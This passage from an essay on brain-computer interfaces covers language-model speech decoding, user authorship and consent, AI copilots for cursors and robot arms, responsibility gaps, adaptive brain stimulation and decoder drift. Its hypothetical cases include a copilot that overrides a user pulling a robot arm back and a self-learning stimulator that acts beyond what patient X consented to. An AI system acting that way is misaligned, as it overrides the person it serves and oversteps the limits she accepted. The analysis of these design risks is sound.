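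The voice was hard to understand. He and colleagues report that listeners who chose from six options matched 94.34% of his sentences correctly, but when listeners wrote down what they heard, they got a median of 43.75% of the words wrong. The second test is closer to conversation, where nobody has a list of options. The BCI still helped, because listeners understood only 4% of his words when he spoke without it.

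A newer decoder has greatly narrowed the gap with text. The University of California's *Brain2voice 2.0* describes a network that predicts both phonemes and features of the sound. *Brain-to-Language Decoding* gives mean listener word error rates of 5.24% and 5.65% for this system. The researchers tested it on recordings, so the error rate in conversation could differ. However, the network used only the signals available up to each moment, as it would have to in live use.

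A decoder without a text model can still have a prior, because a network trained on English sentences can learn which sounds usually follow others. *Brain2Speech-Net* (Chandra, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that passes T12's neural signals to part of an existing text-to-speech model, without decoding text in between. It generated speech in about half the speech's playing time, while comparable systems that decoded text first took more than 1.8 times the playing time. Twenty listeners rated its intelligibility at 3.34 out of 5. On new sentences, an automatic speech recogniser got 47.2% of its words wrong, compared with 22.9% for a system with an n-gram model and 20.6% for one that also used rescoring. The error rate was only 6.8% on recordings from its training data, so results on familiar sentences would be a poor guide to its performance on free speech.

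For authorship, the kind of error matters as well as the number. Listeners are more likely to ask again when they hear a garbled word than when they hear a real but unintended one, such as "living". Voice decoders could lose some of the advantage of making noticeable errors as they improve, because a network that has learned more about English may also turn an unclear signal into a real word the speaker didn't intend. Researchers could check this by counting how many of the remaining errors are real words.

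| Design | What the system adds | Characteristic error | Check before others hear it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word search with an n-gram model | Likely words for uncertain sounds | A common word in place of a rare one | Possible if the text appears first |
| Rescoring by a large language model | A choice among candidate sentences | A fluent sentence in place of the intended one | Possible after the sentence ends |
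| Suggested replies | Words or whole sentences the user hasn't attempted | An acceptable reply she wouldn't have composed | Built in, because she must choose |
| Direct voice synthesis | Sound patterns learned in training | Garbled sounds | None in instantaneous speech |

### Recommendations for user control

Sankaran and colleagues define agency in speech as the ability to author and transmit messages that carry out one's intentions. They recommend a separate detector that starts the decoder only when the user tries to speak, and cite one that detected 98% of attempted words. They also want a control signal unlike speech, such as an attempted hand movement, which the same implant can often detect. The user could make this movement to pause decoding, correct an error or endorse an important message.

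They argue against restricting language models just for the sake of restriction. As long as unaided decoding is poor, a language model brings the output closer to what the user intended, so removing it would weaken the user's authorship. They accept that predictive completion may increase speed but reduce control, and they want each user to set the balance, with different settings for different situations. This seems right, but a user can judge a setting only if she can see what it changes, because a stronger prior makes the text look better whether or not it is closer to what she intended.

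The Utrecht review distinguishes executory control, which determines whether the device speaks and what it says, from guidance control, which lets the user steer an utterance while she is producing it. Designers already know several ways to provide executory control, including a "go" signal and a draft that the user reads or hears first. Guidance control is still mostly an idea. It would require continuous feedback and therefore faster decoding, but van Stuijvenberg and colleagues point out that faster decoding would probably rely more on prediction and so might steer the speech away from what the user intended.

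Direct voice synthesis, which Wairagkar and colleagues published a year after the review, partly solves this problem. T15 heard the voice almost immediately and could change its intonation without waiting for a text model. But the immediate output left him no draft to approve, so this design improves guidance control but gives up some executory control.

### Consent and refusal through a speech BCI

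Suppose a woman with advanced ALS depends on a ventilator, and her doctor asks whether she wants to continue. She tries to say "I won't stop treatment". The decoder gets one vowel wrong and outputs "I want stop treatment". Because that is ungrammatical, the language model scores "I want to stop treatment" higher, which is the opposite of what she meant.

Many of the recommended safeguards don't help here. A speech detector would correctly detect that she was speaking. Her executory control is intact in one sense, because she chose to answer and the device produced an answer. Giving the prior less weight might restore "won't", but in another sentence it could leave a different error uncorrected.

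The endorsement signal is more useful. If the device shows the sentence and she must attempt a hand movement before it counts as her answer, she can withhold the movement. This works only if she can read the screen, has time to do so and doesn't make the movement by habit. The doctor should not rely on asking her to repeat the sentence, because the language model's bias will be the same on the second attempt and may produce the same error, which would then look like confirmation.

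It would be safer not to use open-ended decoding for the decision itself. The device could offer "continue", "stop" and "I'm not sure", with equal prior probabilities. If the recording favours "continue" over "stop" by only 3 to 2, the system should treat that as no answer. Independent attempts multiply the odds, so at 3 to 2 the patient would need 12 attempts to reach 99 to 1. With a hand signal that favours the right answer by 20 to 1, two attempts would give 400 to 1. The doctor can also reverse the question later, so that a patient whose wish is settled has to give the opposite answer. A decoder biased towards "yes" would then produce contradictory answers.

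Van Stuijvenberg and colleagues note that a language model's contribution may raise questions about whether consent is valid, and that researchers have also proposed using BCIs to assess whether a person has the capacity to consent. These problems can combine, because doctors judge capacity partly by whether a patient's answers are coherent, and a language model makes answers more coherent. Keeping separate what Khajehnejad and colleagues call the neural likelihood, the language prior and the decision policy would help an assessor see whether the recording supported "won't" before the prior changed it.

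Doctors should apply the same checks whether or not they agree with the answer. If they accept every decoded "yes" but blame the decoder for every "no", the patient can no longer refuse. The delay is also easier to justify here than in ordinary conversation. The Utrecht review distinguishes expressive speech from instrumental communication, such as making a decision, and finds that hearing a draft first may be perfectly acceptable where continuous conversation isn't the aim.

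### Ordinary speech, interpreters and predictive text

One could fairly object that nobody's words are entirely their own. People make slips, borrow phrases and discover what they think as they talk. Before his implant, T15 depended on an interpreter. Millions of people accept a phone's suggestions without wondering who wrote the message. Van Stuijvenberg and colleagues point out that many older communication aids use predictive language models too.

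The objection refutes the idea that any outside contribution destroys authorship. It also supports Sankaran and colleagues' view that the fair comparison is with what the user could say otherwise. A person who can say only six words a minute leaves most of what she means unsaid. If a language model helps her say ten times as much, with occasional distortions, she may be the author of far more than before.

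The comparison is weaker when it comes to correcting errors. A speaker who says "living" by mistake hears it and can immediately say "livid, I mean". A BCI user has to send the correction through the same decoder and language model, which may produce "living" again. An interpreter can ask the speaker whether she meant "livid", and listeners know that the interpreter is a separate person who might be wrong. A speech BCI may read the sentence aloud in a copy of the user's voice, which encourages listeners to attribute every word to her.

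Predictive text is most like a BCI that shows suggestions and waits for the user to choose. It is less like rescoring, in which the system replaces one likely sentence with another without pointing out the change. Even visible suggestions may influence people. The Utrecht review cites concerns that writing assistants can steer their users' thinking, and a person who relies on one system for nearly all her conversation would be exposed to that influence all day.

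A personalised language model might reduce the problem, since "livid" would become more probable for someone who often uses the word. In an interview study that the review cites, prospective users wanted a model that could express their personality, but some worried that it might reveal too much about them. A personalised model might also make users sound more like their past selves than they want to.

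### Confirmation at conversational speed

Sankaran and colleagues report that prospective users consistently ask for speed and that most want normal conversation, where the gaps between speakers often last only a few hundred milliseconds. Neuroscience News' *Brain-to-Voice AI Streams Natural Speech for People with Paralysis* reports that one earlier system took about eight seconds to produce a sentence, while a streaming version from 2025 produced its first sound within one second. A mandatory check could undo much of that gain in speed.

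An extra three-second check on every sentence would reduce T15's speed modestly. He averaged 56 words a minute and 10.7 words a sentence, or about 11.5 seconds a sentence, so the check would lower his rate to about 44 words a minute. The interruption may do more harm than the lower rate, since a three-second delay can spoil a joke.

The amount of checking can depend on the stakes, as Nagarajan proposes. It could also depend on how much the language model changed. The system could compare the best sentence with and without the language model, and prompt the user only when the two differ in meaning. For "livid" and "living", it would show both words and let the user pick. If the user had to choose in one sentence out of ten and took three seconds each time, the average rate would still be about 55 words a minute. Nobody appears to have measured how often a real user would have to choose.

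Such a check would miss errors that begin in the neural evidence. If the recording had favoured "living", removing the prior would change nothing, and the system would not prompt the user. The user would still need a quick way to reject a sentence without using the speech decoder, such as attempting a hand movement or glancing at a button.

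## Agency: who is acting when an AI system shares control or adjusts stimulation?

When a language model changes a word, the user can often read the result before anyone hears it, but she can't preview a robot arm's movement in the same way. If a copilot straightens the arm's path towards a cup, she sees only the resulting movement and may be unable to tell how much of it was hers.

Three things that normally go together can then come apart. A person has actual control to the extent that the outcome depends on what she is trying to do, so that a different attempt would have led to a different result. She has a sense of agency if she experiences herself as controlling her actions and, through them, events in the world, which is how *Reconceptualizing the sense of agency* defines the term. She is responsible if she should answer for the outcome, morally or in law. A BCI user can have any one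 of these without the other two:

- A woman is calibrating her cursor and believes that the computer is still moving it. In fact the software has just handed it over to her, and one of her attempts drags a file into the bin. She had control, but she didn't feel that she was acting, and nobody would blame her.
- A faulty robot arm replays a stored movement at the exact moment she tries to reach, and knocks over a glass. She feels that she did it, but the arm would have moved that way whatever she attempted, and the fault isn't hers.
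- She knows that her wheelchair sometimes sets off by itself, but she leaves it switched on beside a neighbour's vase and falls asleep in it. The chair breaks the vase. She had no control at that moment and no experience of acting, but she bears some responsibility because she knowingly took the risk.

Control and the feeling of control can also change in opposite directions. *Closed-Loop Neurotechnologies, Agency and Mental Interference* (Tesink, Douglas and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a Parkinson's patient who moves better with an implant but feels alienated from it.

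### Two copilots from UCLA

Engineers at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) tested two AI copilots with three healthy people and one man paralysed from the waist down. *Non-invasive brain-machine interface control with artificial intelligence copilots* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2024), a draft of the paper they published in September 2025, describes the system. Participants wore an EEG cap. The paralysed man attempted to move his left leg, right leg or both, or kept still, and the decoder turned these four states into left, right, up and down. The healthy participants moved their hands and feet.

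Eye movements also show up in EEG, and people look where they want the cursor to go. To keep the decoder from relying on eye movements, the researchers trained it on trials in which the instruction "left leg" could appear anywhere on the screen, so where the user looked did not predict the right answer. Without this step, the man might have been steering the cursor partly with his eyes.

The cursor copilot never receives the EEG. It uses the decoded velocities and the cursor's positions to estimate how probable it is that the user wants each target. Each target then attracts the cursor in proportion to its probability, rather like an electric charge. In simplified form,

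$$v_t = u_t + \sum_i p_i(t)\,F(g_i - x_t)$$

where *u* is the user's decoded velocity, *x* is the cursor's position, *gᵢ* is the position of target *i*, *pᵢ* is its probability and *F* is the pull that a target exerts at a given distance. While the probabilities are about equal, the pulls from opposite targets largely cancel. As the cursor moves up and to the right, the probability of the upper right target rises and its pull begins to dominate. Lee and colleagues trained this copilot by trial and error in a simulator, with artificial decoder output and a reward for moving towards the correct target.

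In the test, a target 2.3 cm wide appeared at one of eight positions around a circle, and the participant had to hold the cursor on it for half a second. *Non-Invasive Brain-Computer Interfaces*, a review, gives the published results. With the copilot, the paralysed man hit 3.9 times as many targets per minute, and the healthy participants hit 2.1 times as many. (The draft's figures were 4.3 and 2.3.)

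The draft also reports that participants took about as long to touch the target with the copilot as without it, but the median time they needed to settle on it fell from 4.74 seconds to 0.05 seconds. So the user did much of the work of moving the cursor to the target, and the copilot kept it from sliding off. The cursor's paths also became straighter, so the copilot helped with reaching the target too.

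The median success rate was 100% for every participant, but this is limited evidence that the user chose the target. Stopping on a wrong target didn't end a trial, so a copilot that ignored the user and visited each position in turn could sometimes have succeeded within the 24 seconds allowed. The average paths are better evidence of the user's control because they ran fairly directly to the correct target.

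The robot-arm copilot follows a much simpler rule. An image-recognition model finds four blocks and four crosses on a table, and the user steers the arm in two dimensions above them. The arm picks up a block when it comes within 2.54 cm of it, and puts the block down when it comes within the same distance of a cross. *AI Co-Pilot Boosts Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interface by Interpreting User Intent* (2025), UCLA Samueli's announcement, describes the AI as inferring users' intent. That overstates what the arm copilot does, because the user selects a block by steering to it and the copilot only times the grip.

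The announcement also reports that the paralysed man moved four blocks in about six and a half minutes with the copilot and could not complete the task without it. The direct comparison comes from an easier task with one block at a time. According to the supplement to the published paper, *Brain–computer interface control with artificial intelligence copilots*, he succeeded in 10 of 32 trials with the copilot and none of 32 alone. In the trials alone, he had to hover over a spot for four seconds to trigger a grip.

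He managed only 31% of these single moves but got 93% of the blocks to the right place in the longer task. Picking up a wrong block ended a single-block trial, while in the longer task he could put it back and try again. Being able to undo the copilot's actions apparently helped him a great deal.

Like the evidence on speech BCIs, these results come from few people. Lee and colleagues stopped testing two other people with paralysed legs after a day because the decoder could not distinguish their attempted leg movements well enough.

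Lee and colleagues measured hit rates, times, paths and errors, but not the participants' sense of agency. Eduardo Fernández, a bioengineer who was not involved in the study, writes in Science Media Centre Spain's *AI used to improve brain-computer interfaces for people with paralysis* (2025) that the AI helps "without taking control away from the user". That is a fair description of the arm copilot, but nobody asked the participants whether they felt in control. Lee and colleagues warn that copilots that share control throughout a task may reduce users' autonomy and frustrate them.

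### Measuring the sense of agency

*Preserving Sense of Agency* (2025) divides measures of the sense of agency into implicit and explicit ones. The best-known implicit measure is intentional binding. People tend to judge an action and its effect as closer together in time when they caused the effect themselves, so researchers ask for time estimates and treat shorter ones as a sign of agency. Explicit measures are questions about how much influence people felt they had. The study uses a six-item questionnaire and notes doubts about whether the implicit measures predict anything that matters to users.

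A paralysed man studied by Noel and colleagues judged that his intention came later when his hand actually moved, which resembles intentional binding. But the researchers varied whether the hand moved, not how much help he had, so the result doesn't show how a copilot would affect such judgments.

*The effects of prediction errors and movement speed on pseudo-haptic sensations*, a study outside BCI research, varied how much control people had over a cursor. Their sense of agency rose steeply with their share of control. Changing the cursor's speed made little difference unless they had full control. This suggests that any help from a copilot reduces the user's sense of agency.

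*Agency-preserving robotic assistance for grasp slip recovery in body-powered prostheses*, by contrast, cites experiments in which people felt more agency with assistance, even when they knew about it, because it improved their performance on a system with unpredictable delays or other disturbances. People can't judge whether they control an erratic system by how well its movements match their effort, so they rely more on whether the task went well. Assistance may not increase their sense of agency if they already feel firmly in control without it.

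An EEG decoder is erratic in this way, and T15's cursor decoder is much less so. If the explanation is right, the same copilot could increase the sense of agency for someone with an EEG cap and reduce it for someone with an implant. Researchers could test this by giving both groups the same few levels of assistance.

### A simulated kitchen with three levels of autonomy

The closest thing to that test is *Levels of shared autonomy in brain-robot interfaces* (Douglas, Di Vincenzo and colleagues, 2026), from the Tokyo company Araya. Thirty healthy people, in 15 pairs, used two robots to serve themselves a meal and a drink in a simulated kitchen. Each pair did the task at three levels of autonomy, in random order. At the first two levels, participants used their gaze to select objects or steer. At every level, they imagined a left or right movement to choose between two options, and could clench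 their jaw to switch if the decoder chose the wrong one.

| Level | What the user decides | Pairs that succeeded | Average time spent giving commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assisted teleoperation | The robot's route, each object and each action | 2 of 15 | 250 seconds |
| Shared autonomy | The robot's destination, each object and each action | 12 of 15 | 143 seconds |
| Full automation | The drink and the meal | 10 of 15 | 17 seconds |

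Participants rated full automation as the least work and the easiest to use, and generally preferred it. The results on agency are weaker. Feelings of being in control differed somewhat across the three levels (*p* = 0.046), but no two levels differed significantly after correction for the three comparisons. Shared autonomy scored higher than full automation (*p* = 0.065). Feelings of helplessness didn't differ. The paper's introduction reports that assisted teleoperation was significantly worse for agency, but its results section doesn't support this.

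The study suggests, but doesn't establish, that people feel more in control when they direct the robot step by step. It also counts against the idea that more control always feels like more agency, because the level with the most user control didn't score highest. This may be because the success rate at that level was low.

The levels also differed in their controls. Under shared autonomy, participants first selected an object by looking at it, so the EEG decoder only had to choose an action. Under full automation, the decoder chose the food and drink, and it was right only 59% of the time on test data. The software waited for three identical results in a row, which would raise accuracy to about 71% if the results were independent. Two people making two choices each would then get all four right only about a quarter of the time. Ten of 15 pairs did better than that, presumably because of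 the jaw clench. Someone who relied on imagined movement alone could find full automation easy and still often get the wrong food or drink. Douglas and colleagues accept that the comparison might have come out differently if participants had selected objects by gaze at every level.

Healthy volunteers may also be poor judges of the trade-off, because they lose nothing lasting by letting a robot act for them for ten minutes. *Semi-Autonomous Robotic Arm Reaching With Hybrid Gaze–Brain Machine Interface* cites earlier work in which users preferred more control, although a robot that took over completely after a brain signal performed better.

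Four of the same researchers worked on a follow-up with a real robot arm, *An Augmented Reality Brain-Robot Interface for Generalist Robot Arm Manipulation* (Zhang, Dossa and colleagues, 2026), which tested only one level of autonomy. Users wore a headset, looked at an object for three seconds and imagined a movement to choose "Place" or "Use". A robot model trained on human demonstrations did everything else. All 18 healthy participants completed tasks such as putting a plate in an oven, though two had to repeat a command. Participants rated workload and usability but not agency.

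The user of an interface like this has almost no part in the movement and influences what happens only through her decisions. *Reconceptualizing the sense of agency* argues that research has concentrated on agency over movements and their effects, and should also study agency over decisions. The oven robot could score poorly on a questionnaire about movement even if its user felt that every choice was hers.

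### From interface to collaborator

In their position paper *Embracing Trustworthy Brain-Agent Collaboration as Paradigm Extension for Intelligent Assistive Technologies*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) propose giving the software a still larger role. Under "brain-agent collaboration", AI agents based on large language models would plan, use tools and adapt to the user as active partners instead of only processing signals. One of their examples is a tutoring system that estimates from EEG how engaged a student is and adjusts the difficulty of the material without any command from her.

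Chen and colleagues consider the objection that such agents will turn users into supervisors. Language models produce plausible errors, and a user who has to watch for them constantly may work harder than before. The researchers reply that agents can become more reliable, state how confident they are, ask when unsure and learn from corrections.

These measures would help, but most of them require more input from the user, and BCI users can give very little. If they answer the agent's questions through an EEG decoder that is right 70% of the time, three vetoes in ten will fail. The kitchen study avoided this problem by using the jaw clench, whose detector was right 96% of the time, but some people with advanced ALS could not clench their jaw. An agent would need less input if it asked few questions and made only changes that the user could undo.

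### A reach that the user no longer wants

Suppose a woman steers a robot arm towards a mug of tea. Halfway there, she sees a child reaching for the same mug and tries to pull the arm back. The copilot assigns a high probability to the mug being her target and completes the reach, and hot tea spills over the child's hand.

Whether she could have stopped the arm depends on how the system combines the two commands. A common method is a weighted average,

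$$v = (1-\alpha)\,u + \alpha\,r$$

where *u* is the user's command, *r* is the robot's and α is the robot's share. Let 1 be full speed towards the mug and −1 full speed away from it. If α is 0.7 and she pulls back as hard as she can, her command contributes −0.3 and the robot's contributes 0.7, so the arm keeps moving towards the mug at 0.4 of full speed. If she simply stops trying, it moves at 0.7. She can reverse the arm only if α is below 0.5. Many copilots raise α as they grow more confident of the goal, which makes them hardest to stop just before they arrive.

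The system could avoid this by lowering α whenever the two commands point in different directions. *Shared Autonomy Assisted by Impedance-Driven Anisotropic Guidance Field* (2026) measures that disagreement in an experiment without a BCI. People steered a robot towards one of several objects with a game controller or a similar device, and partway there a sound signalled them to switch to another. Copilots for BCIs need the same test, because participants in the UCLA cursor task had one target at a time and no reason to change their minds.

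The interface with the oven robot handles a change of mind badly. If the user looks away before the system has settled on an action, the menu disappears and nothing happens. If she looks away within five seconds after it has settled, the robot carries out the opposite action. Zhang and colleagues designed this reversal to correct decoding errors. It works well when the user still wants one of the two actions, but not when she wants neither, for example because she has just noticed a child's hand.

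Some systems make committing to an action a separate step. *NeuroCommitSSM* (2026) combines EEG, muscle signals and gaze into a score from 0 to 1 for how ready the user is to act, and uses it to switch a robot between holding, assisting and committing. A filter ignores brief changes in the score so that a flickering signal doesn't start a movement, but it could also delay the stop when the user changes her mind. Requiring a long, steady signal to start and only a brief one to stop would be safer. Nguyen and Mayer (2026), in *When Noticing Is Not a Command*, go further with a household cleaning robot by treating EEG signals as proposals that the user can confirm or veto.

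After the accident, the woman's feelings would be a poor guide to what happened. She might feel that she spilled the tea, because the arm went where she had first sent it. If the system had recorded *u*, *r* and α throughout the reach, anyone could see that she was pulling back and the robot overrode her.

### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers argue that harms like this one may leave nobody to hold responsible. Tesink and colleagues refer to Matthias's 2004 paper on the "responsibility gap". Applied to a BCI, the argument runs roughly as follows:

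1. People should answer for a harm only if they had enough control over it and could have foreseen it.
2. When a learning system selects an action, the user, the doctor and the designer may each lack that control or foresight.
3. The system cannot answer for the harm itself, because it lacks the capacities that blame requires.
4. Some of these harms are nonetheless wrongs for which somebody ought to answer.
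5. There are therefore wrongs for which nobody can fairly answer.

The second premise is doubtful in the case of the tea, because any engineer can predict that users will change their minds, even though nobody could have predicted that child's hand. A designer who lets α rise above 0.5 has chosen to build an arm that its user can't reverse. The premise is more plausible if the system raised α by itself over months because a tired user kept accepting its help (a case of neuroadaptive overfitting), though even then somebody decided not to set an upper limit.

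One can also reject the first premise for some purposes. The law often makes employers pay for their employees' mistakes, and manufacturers pay for defective products, without proof that they could have prevented the particular harm. This closes the gap for compensation but not for blame, which seems to require that someone did something wrong.

The fourth premise assumes that these cases involve more than bad luck. If a careful team built and tested the arm and it failed in a way nobody could have expected, the family may be owed treatment and a better arm, but not someone to blame. People tend to look for someone to blame anyway, and with a BCI they are likely to settle on the user, because the arm seemed to move at her will. Being wrongly blamed may therefore be a greater danger to her than nobody being held responsible.

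Rejecting the third premise doesn't help much. Tesink and colleagues discuss views on which some AI systems count as moral agents in a minimal sense, but they distinguish this from responsibility. A minimal agent still can't pay compensation or feel remorse. Chen and colleagues list accountability in shared control among the ethical risks of their proposal. Their remedies are regulation, transparency and human oversight, which should make accidents rarer but don't determine who is responsible for them.

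The gap therefore looks narrower than the argument implies. It is widest where a system changes a lot after its last check, keeps no record of who commanded what, and acts in ways its user can't observe.

### Stimulation that adjusts itself

All three conditions can hold for a device that stimulates the brain. In deep brain stimulation, surgeons place electrodes deep in the brain and connect them to a pulse generator, usually in the chest. Conventional devices stimulate continuously at the same settings until a clinician changes them. Adaptive devices also record brain activity and adjust the stimulation in response, forming a closed loop that needs no command from the patient.

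In Parkinson's disease, a common control signal is beta activity, a rhythm of about 13 to 30 Hz that tends to be stronger when movement is slow and stiff. A simple controller with two thresholds works like this:

$$s_{t+1} = \begin{cases} \min(s_t + \Delta,\; s_{\max}) & \text{if } b_t > \theta_{\text{high}} \\ \max(s_t - \Delta,\; s_{\min}) & \text{if } b_t < \theta_{\text{low}} \\ s_t & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

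Here *b* is the strength of the beta rhythm, *s* is the stimulation current, Δ is the size of one step and the two θs are the thresholds. The clinician sets the thresholds and the limits on the current. If the limits are 2 and 3 milliamps, the device can only adjust the current within that range, and it can't stimulate through another electrode.

Trials for Parkinson's disease have been encouraging but limited. *Chronic adaptive deep brain stimulation versus conventional stimulation in Parkinson's disease* (Oehrn, Cernera and colleagues, 2024) compared adaptive stimulation with carefully tuned constant stimulation in four men, who didn't know which they were getting. Their controllers used a faster rhythm, gamma. Adaptive stimulation roughly halved the time the men spent with their most bothersome symptom. In a larger trial, Bronte-Stewart and colleagues (2025) switched people who were already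 doing well on constant stimulation to an adaptive version, and most did about as well as before. Participants weren't randomly assigned to either type, so the trial can't show that adaptive stimulation is better. Both trials judged the devices mainly by movement symptoms.

Psychiatric uses are at an earlier stage. *Right to mental integrity and neurotechnologies* describes a woman whose depression had begun in childhood and not responded to several drugs. Scangos and colleagues implanted a device that stimulated her brain only when activity linked to her symptoms crossed a threshold.

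A mood stimulator can change what the user wants, whereas a copilot changes what happens after she has formed an intention, so she can compare the result with what she wanted. If stimulation makes her more impulsive, she may act on every impulse with a full sense of agency and afterwards endorse what she did. Her approval is then weaker evidence that the device is serving her, because the stimulation may have helped to produce it.

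### Patient X and the limits of consent

Tesink and colleagues ask whether such a device could infringe a person's rights over her own mind by going beyond what she agreed to. In their hypothetical case, patient X has an implant for depression. She consents to a self-learning algorithm that will adjust her stimulation, and she learns that it should act on serotonin, as her antidepressants did. After several months, the algorithm detects the start of a depressive episode and starts stimulating her brain's dopamine-based reward circuits instead. The episode doesn't develop, but X becomes euphoric and impulsive and has trouble controlling herself.

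Tesink and colleagues consider three replies. The first is that if anyone infringed X's rights, it was the designer, but they answer that the designer's control shrinks as the algorithm learns. The second is that the doctor is to blame, but the doctor didn't choose this stimulation and may not have known about it until X's mood changed. The third is that X agreed to an adaptive device and so to whatever it did. They compare this with a surgeon who has consent to remove an ovarian cyst, sees spots on another organ and operates on those too. Consent to one procedure doesn't cover the other, and an adaptive device should not get the "carte blanche" that surgeons are denied.

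That leaves the device as the possible infringer. Tesink and colleagues assume, for the sake of argument, that a system can be a moral agent if it acts autonomously, interacts with its surroundings and adapts, even if it isn't conscious. They acknowledge that many philosophers reject this. But if the device is an agent, it must also be a separate agent from X, since people usually hold rights against others and not against themselves. They distinguish three possibilities:

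- The device and X are two agents. The device can then infringe her rights as another person could.
- The device has become part of X's own agency, because it helps to produce so many of her mental states. The euphoria is then no more an infringement than a memory that comes to mind unbidden.
- The two form a hybrid agent, sometimes acting together and sometimes apart. Whether the device infringed her rights depends on which was the case at the time, and this may be very hard to tell. Joint action normally requires each party to know what the other intends, and X can't know that about an opaque algorithm.

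If the second possibility is right, the more deeply a device shapes its user's mind, the less her rights protect her from it, although that is when she seems to need protection most. Tesink and colleagues recognise this risk and suggest that other safeguards may have to take over. It could also be a reason to doubt the approach. X's complaint is that something altered her mind in a way she hadn't agreed to, and that complaint seems just as strong however many agents there are.

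Patient X can direct her complaint at people instead. Whoever let the algorithm move from one brain circuit to another, without a limit or a warning, exposed her to something she hadn't accepted. Tesink and colleagues reject a safeguard that makes the device wait for a doctor's approval, because a delay could be harmful when an episode or seizure is starting. But a fixed limit, like the one on current in the Parkinson's controller, lets the device respond at once, though only within the range X accepted. Her case depends on a device without such a limit, so it is more useful as a warning to designers than as a description of the trials so far.

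Others would dispute that this is wrongful interference. *The Mystery of Mental Integrity* argues that the concept of mental integrity is most plausible if it covers only technologies that bypass a person's reasoning in ways that reliably alienate her from her own mental states. The stimulation bypasses X's reasoning, but if she enjoys the euphoria and regards it as her own, she may not be alienated. This definition could therefore exclude the kind of interference that people find most appealing. Whether the law should recognise a right to mental integrity is a separate question.

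*What Should We Do With People Who Cannot or Do Not Want* takes a more permissive view of medical devices, holding that the law has no general need to intervene if a patient has given informed consent to all the possible side effects and can stop the stimulation or have it adjusted. X does not clearly meet either condition. Nobody had told her that the device might move to her reward circuits, and while she is euphoric and impulsive, she may be unable to decide to switch it off even with the remote control in her hand.

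Her doctor should probably bring the stimulation back within the agreed range and then ask whether she wants the new pattern. Her answer still wouldn't be neutral, because without the extra stimulation her depression may return and bias her judgment the other way. It would be better to ask her before the implant is switched on, while she can still say which changes in herself she would accept and who should step in if the device goes further.

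## Drift: changing signals, self-updating decoders and users who adapt

A user's agreement before surgery has to hold for years, and most parts of a BCI change in that time. Drift is a change in the relation between neural signals and intended output, or in the decoder that tracks that relation. Researchers often call the signals nonstationary. He and colleagues count long-term stability among the main challenges in bringing implanted speech systems into ordinary care.

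Drift can come from the electrodes and surrounding tissue, the user's strategy or illness, the decoder's own updates, or new software that engineers install. The user may just see more wrong words on the screen in every case, but these causes need different repairs.

### Threads, voices and software releases

*Plug-and-Play Stability for Intracortical Brain-Computer Interfaces* (Fan, Hahn and colleagues, 2023) lists several causes of drift on the recording side: arrays move, materials degrade and neurons change their behaviour. The average firing rate near an electrode can change within minutes, while the movements to which a neuron responds tend to change over days.

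The change was more drastic for Neuralink's first participant, Noland Arbaugh. In the weeks after his surgery in January 2024, some of the threads in his cortex pulled out. Neuralink disclosed in May that he had lost working electrodes and that his cursor control had slowed. Its engineers responded without another surgery by making the recording software more sensitive to the combined activity of many neurons and revising the cursor decoder. The company reported that his scores then rose above their original level. The repair helped him, but it shows that a user can score well after a serious loss of hardware, with fewer working electrodes left if more fail.

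T15's electrodes were much steadier. Card and colleagues found that after 19 months, more than 90% of the electrodes on each array still picked up spikes at least twice a second. They also mapped how much each electrode's activity changed between rest and speech, and compared maps from different days. On a scale where 1 means the same pattern and 0 an unrelated one, similarity stayed above 0.6 on three of the four arrays, even for days more than 18 months apart. But these maps only show which electrodes respond to speech in general. The finer patterns that separate one phoneme from another could have changed more, so the result doesn't mean that a decoder from the first month would still work.

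The larger change came from T15 himself. When he switched from voiced to silent speech, the decoder became less accurate because the network received different patterns for the same words, though no electrode had failed. Advancing ALS could have a similar effect by weakening a person's attempts to speak. Recordings made at rest and during cursor control can help distinguish such a change from a hardware fault. A failing electrode should alter those recordings too, whereas a new way of speaking should mainly affect the recordings of speech.

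Software releases can change both the system and the test used to judge it. On day 467, Card and colleagues changed the cursor's speed settings, which made it easier for T15 to stop on small buttons. The improvement showed up in a formal grid test but not in his daily calibration scores, because the calibration targets were large enough to hit with a fast, imprecise cursor. For the same reason, those scores might not have revealed a loss of precision. On day 621 the team made the calibration task harder, so daily scores from before and after that date come from different tests.

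### How T15's speech decoder updates itself

T15's decoder starts each day as a network that has already learned from labelled recordings of earlier days. For the newest version, this initial training takes 24 to 36 hours. While he talks, the software adapts the network in the background:

1. It rescales every feature by its average and spread over the last 5 to 20 utterances. This removes simple shifts, such as an electrode that has become slightly more active overall.
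2. After five or six new sentences, it creates an input layer for that day. In the newest version, the layer adds a learned list of numbers, *b*, to the features at each time step, so that $x'_t = x_t + b_{\text{today}}$.
3. It assigns each new sentence at random, with a 67% chance of going into the training set and a 33% chance of going into the validation set, which it uses only for testing.
4. It trains on batches of 64 sentences from the current day and three randomly chosen earlier days. The old sentences keep the network from fitting a handful of new ones and forgetting the rest.
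5. It trains in rounds of 10 batches, up to 500 batches a session, and keeps a new version only if the version does better on the validation sentences.

The labels come from up to 20 prompted sentences at the start of the day, which T15 can skip, and then from the conversational sentences he confirms as correct. He marked about a third of his sentences "mostly correct" or "incorrect", and these have no reliable text to learn from. The training data therefore contain too many sentences that the decoder already handles well. If the decoder keeps getting a new colleague's name wrong, that name may stay out of the training data for a long time.

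The validation step protects him from many bad updates. If a round of training makes the network worse at recognising what he said that morning, the software discards the update. But the protection depends on the validation labels, which come from the same sources as the training labels.

Suppose a less careful user often tries to say "livid", sees "living" and accepts it. Five of 100 validation sentences have this wrong label. In those five, the old network correctly scores the sounds of "livid" higher, but the language model still outputs "living". A new network has learned to score "living" higher. Both networks make the same mistakes in four other sentences.

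| Network | Sentences that disagree with the labels | Sentences that disagree with what she tried to say |
|---|---|---|
| Old | 9 | 4 |
| New | 4 | 9 |

The software would install the new network, which is worse. Random labelling errors do less harm here. If she sometimes presses the wrong rating button, neither network can predict when, so both networks' scores fall by about the same amount and the comparison remains fair.

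The validation set is also small early in the day. On average it holds two of the first six sentences, and the software may compare dozens of versions on the same few sentences, so some will score best by luck. Mixing in sentences from earlier days should reduce this problem, since a version has to fit those too.

There is no sign that errors of this kind built up in T15's system. He rated sentences strictly, the share he marked as correct rose in later months, and he still scored above 99% on prompted sentences, where the correct text doesn't depend on his ratings. A user who rates more leniently would have less protection against these errors.

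### Labels from prompts, language models and clicks

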